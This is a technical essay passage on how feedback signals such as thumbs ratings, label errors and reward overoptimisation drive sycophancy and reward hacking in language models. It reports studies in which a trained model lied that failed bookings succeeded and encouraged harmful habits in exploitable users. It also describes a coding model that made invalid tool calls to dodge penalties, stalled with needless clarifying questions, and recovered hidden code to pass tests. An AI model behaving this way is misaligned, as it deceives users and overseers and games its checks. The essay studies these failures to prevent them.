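*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by Meta researchers, includes ratings from people in that position. It separates agreement that the user's claim deserves from agreement that it doesn't. A language model graded how far each response validated the user. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more validating response was preferred than the less validating one.

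| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users comparing chatbots | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for validation is weak, and much of it is a preference for agreeing with people who are right. But Chatbot Arena's users, who are the most similar to ChatGPT's users, strongly favoured validation of invalid moral claims. The three datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so the differences between them can't be attributed to the raters alone.

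### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a preference of this kind makes a model more sycophantic. Let $p$ be the probability that the model agrees with a user's false belief before preference training. When the KL penalty $\beta$ is large, the change in that probability is approximately:

$$\Delta p \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{other}}\big)$$

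Here $\bar r_{\text{agree}}$ is the average reward of responses that agree with the false belief, and $\bar r_{\text{other}}$ is the average reward of the rest. Sycophancy therefore grows if responses that agree get a higher average reward than the others.

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.2 higher than every other response. The optimal policy then agrees with it 39% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ and 76% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. A model that never agreed with the false belief would stay at zero, because there would be no agreeing responses to reinforce.

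Shapira and colleagues show that, with weaker penalties, sycophancy can grow even if corrections receive higher rewards on average, provided that a few agreeing responses receive extremely high rewards. In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and this changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level.

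Real training has had more mixed effects on sycophancy. Two forms decreased when Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of several responses, but some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so preference training can't have been its only source.

### Sycophancy that feedback didn't create

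Two studies from 2026 trace sycophancy through the training of open models, whose developers release a copy after each stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three such models on factual questions, opinions and social advice. After supervised fine-tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On social advice, for example, OLMo 3's score was 52.9% after pretraining, 83.9% after supervised fine-tuning and 87.9% after preference training.

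In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that different forms of sycophancy appear at different stages of training. They ran 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and measured how far a user's claim moved the probability of each answer. This method detects influence that counting changed answers would miss. For example, if a claim cuts the correct answer's lead from 3 to 1 on a logarithmic scale, it has influenced the model strongly, but the model still gives the correct answer.

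Straight after pretraining, every model deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable source's. At that stage, the models mostly did not drop a correct answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did, including those with only supervised fine-tuning.

These results weaken the common claim that human approval is the main source of sycophancy. They don't rule out the thumbs reward as a cause of sycophancy in GPT-4o, because none of these open models was trained on thumbs from a chat service. They also fit the formula from Shapira and colleagues, in which preference training amplifies only what the model already does. If a model is already sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning, a biased reward can amplify that behavior.

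### Training on simulated thumbs

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how training on users' thumbs ratings could affect a model. They placed Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, in simulated conversations about personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics. Other language models played the users and rated the responses. After each round, the researchers used KTO to train the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

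When every user gave feedback that the model could exploit, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed and users tended to give bad ratings if the assistant mentioned the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In the conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage harmful habits, such as drug use, when users wanted encouragement.

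The researchers then made only some users exploitable. These users rewarded the model for encouraging a harmful habit, while the rest rewarded it for good advice. Background details in the prompt suggested each user's character, such as being gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the details didn't mention gullibility.

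An average over all users would barely show this harm. If the model gave harmful advice to all of the 2% and to nobody else, 98% of conversations would look normal. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. An A/B test would also average over all users, and the exploited users would raise the model's score.

Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about who will rate its response. A chatbot with memory does have information about its users. Memory can also increase sycophancy without any training on feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph user profile directly before a question and measured how often 14 models agreed inappropriately. The rate rose by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o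 Mini. The users were synthetic, but the result makes it harder to attribute the GPT-4o episode to training on thumbs ratings alone.

Williams and colleagues also tried to reduce the harmful behaviour by mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training examples. This did little to reduce the behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking conversations, the filtering stopped the model from lying about success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

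The experiment shows that a thumbs reward can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't show that this has happened in a real product. Every user was simulated, and the researchers concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful, so the effect isn't specific to one small model.

### Who clicks?

OpenAI does not state in either of its accounts what share of responses get a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or how that share varies between countries, languages or groups of users. The people who click most have the most influence on a reward based on these ratings, and they may not be typical users.

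Suppose 1,000 people receive a flattering answer. If 300 are delighted and 3% of them click thumbs-up, the answer gets 9 positive ratings. If the other 700 are mildly annoyed and 0.5% of them click thumbs-down, it gets 3 or 4 negative ones. About 72% of the ratings are then positive, although most people disliked the answer.

Different habits between language groups could cause another error. In this invented example, 80% of responses please users in both languages.

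| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up after a good response | 2% | 1% |
| Thumbs-down after a bad response | 2% | 10% |
| Share of all thumbs that are positive | 80% | 29% |

A reward model trained on these ratings would score responses in language B much lower than equally good responses in language A. Like a reward model that penalises African American Language, it could still rank responses within language B correctly, but the policy could get a higher reward by switching to language A. KTO is more vulnerable because it has no separate baseline for each language, and frequent thumbs-down would directly reduce the probability of responses in language B.

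As with hearts, a developer could check for this by comparing the thumbs given to responses that speakers of each language separately rate as equally good, and then adjust each language's scores to compensate.

### What OpenAI said it would change

OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and it didn't promise to stop using them. In its first account, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when people later regret following bad advice, but it would help less with users who enjoy flattery for months.

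OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some releases, to let volunteers try a model early. Hands-on testing matters most for problems that nobody has named yet, such as the later spread of the word "goblin", which a sycophancy test wouldn't have detected.

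Replacing users with an LLM judge wouldn't necessarily remove the pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained Llama 3.2 3B on each rubric and on a counterpart that favoured the opposite value. For all 20 values, the original rubric produced more inappropriate agreement than its counterpart, averaging 39.9% versus 36.9%. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

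Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned in Fortune that telling a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it to avoid obvious sycophancy. The booking assistant that stopped lying and started discouraging customers had learned something similar, so a sycophancy test should cover subtle sycophancy as well as open flattery.

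## How errors in the signal become errors in behaviour

Wrong labels change a model's behaviour when they change the average reward of some kinds of response relative to others. If labels were wrong equally often for every kind of response, training would be less efficient but would still favour the responses that people like. Sarcasm, politeness and dialect do more harm because they make wrong labels more common for some kinds of response than for others.

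### When errors weaken a reward and when they reverse it

Suppose users truly approve of some kind of response with probability $q$. The signal wrongly accepts a share $a$ of the responses they dislike and wrongly rejects a share $b$ of those they like. The average reward is then:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = (1-b)\,q + a\,(1-q) = a + (1-a-b)\,q$$

Suppose $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$ for every response. A response that 70% of users like then receives an average reward of 0.59, and one that 50% like receives 0.45. The errors shrink the gap between them from 0.2 to 0.14. This affects the optimal policy in the same way as raising the KL penalty $\beta$ from 0.1 to about 0.14, so a developer can compensate by lowering $\beta$.

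Constant errors preserve the order when $a + b$ is below 1 and reverse it when $a + b$ is above 1. The bug that flipped the sign of the reward in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment is the extreme case of this reversal.

Errors that depend on style can reverse the ranking of responses at much lower error rates. In another invented example, users often thank the assistant when it is charming but fails at the task. When it succeeds but is blunt, they acknowledge it so curtly that their approval often isn't recorded in the signal.

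| Response | True approval $q$ | False accepts $a$ | False rejects $b$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.505 |
| Charming | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.650 |

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either response, and $\beta$ is 0.1. With correct labels, the optimal policy would give the blunt response about 7 times as often as the charming one. With these labels, it gives the charming response about 4 times as often as the blunt one.

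A developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss this. The signal is correct for 77.5% of the blunt responses and 75% of the charming ones, so it seems to treat the two styles almost equally. The harm comes from the direction of the errors. With the other rates unchanged, a false-accept rate just above 11% for charming responses would be enough to reverse the order.

The effect of errors also depends on whether they vary between responses or between users. The policy chooses among responses to the same prompt, so misreading one group's reactions equally often for every response doesn't change which response scores highest, but the model learns less from that group. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 0.05 for speakers of White Mainstream English (WME), and 0.2 and 0.3 for speakers of African American Language (AAL). A true lead of 0.2 shrinks to 0.18 for WME speakers and 0.10 for AAL speakers.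 At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gives WME speakers the better response 6 times as often as the worse one, but AAL speakers only 2.7 times as often.

### Flipped preferences

For preference pairs, the simplest error is a random flip, in which the label names the wrong response with probability $\varepsilon$. If people truly prefer one response with probability $p$, the labels favour it with probability:

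$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

For example, flipping 20% of labels turns a true 80% preference into a measured 68%. The gap between the two Bradley-Terry scores falls from 1.39 to 0.75, a little over half its original size.

The same label flips weaken strong preferences more. They turn a 99% preference into 79% and reduce the reward gap from 4.6 to 1.35. A reward model trained on these labels would therefore give a near-unanimous preference, such as one against a dangerous answer, similar weight to an ordinary matter of taste. It would still rank the answers in the same order, but a safety preference may be too weak to outweigh other rewards.

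### Why a rare error can fill the training data

If a model rarely succeeds, even a strict filter can leave many failures in the training data. Suppose a model succeeds at 13% of its tasks, and the signal used as the filter accepts 60% of successes and 3% of failures. Of 1,000 attempts, the signal accepts 78 successes and 26 failures, so a quarter of the accepted examples are failures.

The filter in this invented case is still useful, because it raises the share of successes from 13% to 75%. Filtering always raises that share when $a + b$ is below 1. But a weaker agent produces worse filtered data. If the agent's success rate drops to 5%, almost half the examples selected using the same signal are failures.

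Averages also don't show two problems that contributed to the collapses in Kongsilp's shopping experiment. A small set of examples can, by chance, contain a much higher proportion of failures than expected. And the failures that are counted as successes because the user gave up politely can resemble one another, so training on them reinforces one specific mistake.

### Missing examples at Cursor

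Even perfect labels can mislead if the developer discards some of the examples. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, provides an example. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on its users' behaviour. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor serves a version of the model, turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the weights, and tests for regressions before releasing the result.

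Part of the reward comes from the edits Composer makes to a user's code. Jackson and colleagues don't list the other parts. They report an A/B test of Composer 1.5 in which the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, given without sample sizes or margins of error. It is unclear whether the dissatisfied messages also served as a reward.

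Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward.

Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and training leaves out broken calls. An honest attempt with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average, so training makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely. Broken calls are never penalised, so they become more likely as honest attempts become less likely. In this example, that happens on every task where the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

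In a related problem, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward kept favouring them however rarely the model edited. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward, though the post doesn't describe the new formula. Penalising each question slightly could fix the problem. If a good edit earns 1, a bad one −1 and a question −0.2, the model does best by editing whenever its chance of success is above 40%.

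Length limits can create the same kind of gap. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers training in simulated coding sessions, cites earlier work in which developers excluded responses over the maximum length from training and found that output length grew too quickly. Cursor kept such responses in training.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real users provide the reward than when a benchmark does, because users trying to get work done notice when the model cheats. This is plausible for broken tool calls, which leave the work undone, but less convincing for flattery, which ChatGPT's users rewarded. The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want. In both of Cursor's cases, the flaw was in how the company processed the data, which no user could see.

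A chat service can lose data in the same way. If disappointed users tend to leave without reacting, and the developer discards conversations that have no reaction, the most disappointing responses are the least likely to be penalised.

### What happens when optimisation continues

The formulas so far use fixed error rates. In practice, training changes the policy's responses, and the reward model may be less accurate on the new ones. Over-optimisation occurs when the reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

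Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs and optimised policies against these smaller models. They then used the gold model's score as the true measure of the quality of the policies' responses.

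They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks one, while reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma\log d)$$

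The constant $\alpha$ describes the initial gain, and $\gamma$ how quickly it erodes. Both depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\gamma)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000.

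Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline, although the reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The KL penalty, which is standard in this kind of training, made training settle earlier but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. Its effect was therefore similar to stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

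Their explanation for the decline matches the distinction between constant and style-dependent errors. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed with an average of 0. For responses with score $\hat x$, the average true quality is:

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat x] = \hat x\;\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

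If the errors vary as much as the quality does, a response that scores 2 has a true quality of 1 on average. Half of the apparent gain is not real, but responses with higher scores are still better on average, so independent errors of this kind can't make quality fall.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model gives them higher scores, and the policy then writes answers beyond the length at which more text helps. They also describe features that correlate with quality without causing it, as "bye" correlated with heart reactions at Meta.

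The gold-model experiment leaves out labelling errors, which matter most for user reactions. The same gold model supplied the labels and scored the result, so the labels were correct by definition. A classifier that counts sarcastic thanks as approval produces wrong labels. Training a reward model on more of them would make it better at predicting the classifier's mistakes, and the measured score could keep rising while users became less satisfied.

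The same limit applies to collecting fresh labels during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the optimisation into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add $\gamma d\log k$ to the final gold score if $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ stay the same in every round. New rounds correct a reward model's mistakes about unfamiliar responses, but not a misreading the labeller repeats each time.

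Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Adding a correction for length didn't stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

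A newer result relates the useful amount of optimisation to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the average gain in true reward over the starting policy is at most roughly:

$$\sigma_r\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with $M$ arises because the comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about the others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant response among those compared. The expected maximum of many normally distributed values grows very slowly with their number.

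To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those pairs. The predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

A developer should therefore allow more optimisation only as the data grows, and then only slightly more. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising $K$ by about 2.3. If the amount of data limits the gain and $p$ is close to 1, it would take about a trillion comparisons to double the gain achieved with 1,000.

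The form of the law also holds with noisy labels, but the model assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on how close the two responses are in quality. Misread sarcasm doesn't fit this assumption, because a clearly bad response can still draw a reaction that a classifier reliably mistakes for praise.

### Correcting for a known rate of flips

If labels are wrong at random and the developer knows how often, a change to the loss can remove the bias. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose this loss for a pair in which the label prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$:

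$$\hat{\mathcal L}(y_w,y_l) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal L(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

$\mathcal L$ is the ordinary DPO loss and $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate, which must be below 0.5. The subtracted term is the loss for the opposite label. When the whole expression is averaged over random flips, the contributions from wrong labels cancel, leaving exactly the loss on clean labels.

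The method needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data at a flip rate of $\varepsilon$. This is about 2.8 times as much at a 20% flip rate and 25 times as much at 40%.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped at random. A sentiment classifier defined the true reward, with a maximum of about 1. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 and the corrected version 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. With a separate reward model and PPO, the correction raised the average from 0.78 to 0.94. It also helped on Anthropic's public preference data without added noise, improving Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51.2% over the starting model, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO.

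These experiments support the correction for random flips, but it can do harm when errors are systematic. Chowdhury and colleagues show that their loss raises the weight of every training pair, including mislabelled ones, by $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$ this adds 2 to a weight that never exceeds 1 in ordinary DPO. When flips are random, correct labels for similar pairs outweigh the wrong ones. But if a classifier reverses every sarcastic reaction to a certain kind of failure, there are no correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones, and the added weight moves the policy further in the wrong direction.

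### Measuring errors separately for each group

The formula for the average reward can also be run backwards. A developer who knows $a$ and $b$ can recover the true approval rate:

$$q = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\tilde r]-a}{1-a-b}$$

The result for the blunt and charming responses depends on whether the developer uses each style's own error rates or rates pooled across both styles. The table assumes equal numbers of responses in each style.

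| Response | True approval | Average reward | Corrected with pooled rates | Corrected with each style's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Charming | 0.50 | 0.650 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Pooled rates ($a \approx 0.27$, $b \approx 0.22$) give the right average over all responses but nearly double the charming response's undeserved lead. Separate rates restore the correct values.

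To find separate error rates, a developer must audit each group or style, comparing the signal's labels with what the users really thought. The best source is the users themselves, as in Oprea and Magdy's sarcasm study, where writers labelled their own tweets. The audit has to include responses the signal rejected as well as those it accepted. Measuring a false-accept rate near 10% to within 3 percentage points takes about 380 disliked responses per group, and measuring false rejects takes a similar number of liked ones.

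An audit requires only that error rates be roughly constant within each group, not that errors be random overall. It can detect a bias against a dialect if the developer knows which messages are in that dialect. Sarcasm is harder to audit this way, because a developer who could reliably identify sarcastic messages would already have solved most of the problem. A practical substitute is to group responses by the kind of failure, such as repeating a mistake after an apology, and check whether the false-accept rate is higher in those groups. Error rates can also change as the policy's style changes, so one audit before training isn't enough.

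### Removing unreliable users

Some wrong labels come from people who give bad feedback on purpose. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether a developer can find such users from their records. They trained a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones on 200 messages, about 10 per user. Half of the simulated users labelled everything correctly, and the rest were trolls. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time, and other kinds followed different patterns, such as labelling at random or calling everything safe.

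Their method trains a model on part of the data and compares its predictions with the users' labels on the rest. It removes users who disagree with the model too often, then individual examples where the remaining users disagree with it. The table shows the final classifier's error rate with ordinary trolls and with "gaslight" trolls, who submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and always label them safe.

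| Training data | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 31% | 21% |
| Without suspicious examples | 19% | 31% |
| Without suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Without either | 12% | 28% |
| Without any mislabelled examples (ideal) | 8% | 5% |

The combined filter achieved most of the possible improvement against ordinary trolls, although only 54% of the examples it removed were ones it was meant to catch. When every user was honest, it raised the error rate from 4% to 5%.

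Ju and colleagues found that no method helped against gaslight trolls. In a chat service, the closest equivalent may be users who praise a model only for breaking its safety rules. Their praise is consistent, and the training data may contain few correct labels for the same kind of response.

Filtering looks for users who are wrong repeatedly, so it doesn't assume that errors are random. But it treats users who often disagree with the model as unreliable, when the fault may be the model's. As an invented example, suppose the model disagrees with 10% of the labels from most honest users but 30% of those from honest users who write in AAL. A rule that removes anyone with at least 5 disagreements in 10 labels would remove about 0.2% of the first group and 15% of the second, and the next model would learn from even less AAL. A developer can easily check for this effect by comparing removal rates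 between groups.

The filter doesn't help with misread sarcasm either. A classifier labels the user's reaction from their message, and if the model makes the same mistake as the classifier, the two agree and the filter keeps the example.

### Checking the result

A verified outcome, such as a passed software test or a refund recorded in a database, doesn't depend on how the user writes. Rewarding verified outcomes therefore avoids errors from misreading sarcasm, politeness or dialect, and it also catches failures the user hasn't noticed.

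A reward based on tests can still be hacked. Cursor trained a later model, Composer 2.5, partly on tasks in which the agent rebuilds a feature missing from a program and tests determine the reward. *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents* (DevOps) reports that the model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another case decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Cursor found these problems with monitoring tools and warned that large-scale training requires increasing care.

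Many qualities of a response cannot be tested by checking a result. A developer can check a database to confirm that a refund was issued, but not to find out whether the assistant was condescending about it. An essay or a piece of advice may have no checkable result at all. In these cases, developers still depend on people's reactions or an automated judge.

Verified outcomes can also improve the signal where they aren't available as a reward. On tasks with a checkable result, a developer can compare a reaction classifier's judgements with the actual results and calculate the false-accept and false-reject rates for each group of users. Those rates would include both cases where the classifier misread a message and cases where the user misjudged the result. To separate the two, the developer could ask a sample of users whether they thought the task had succeeded.
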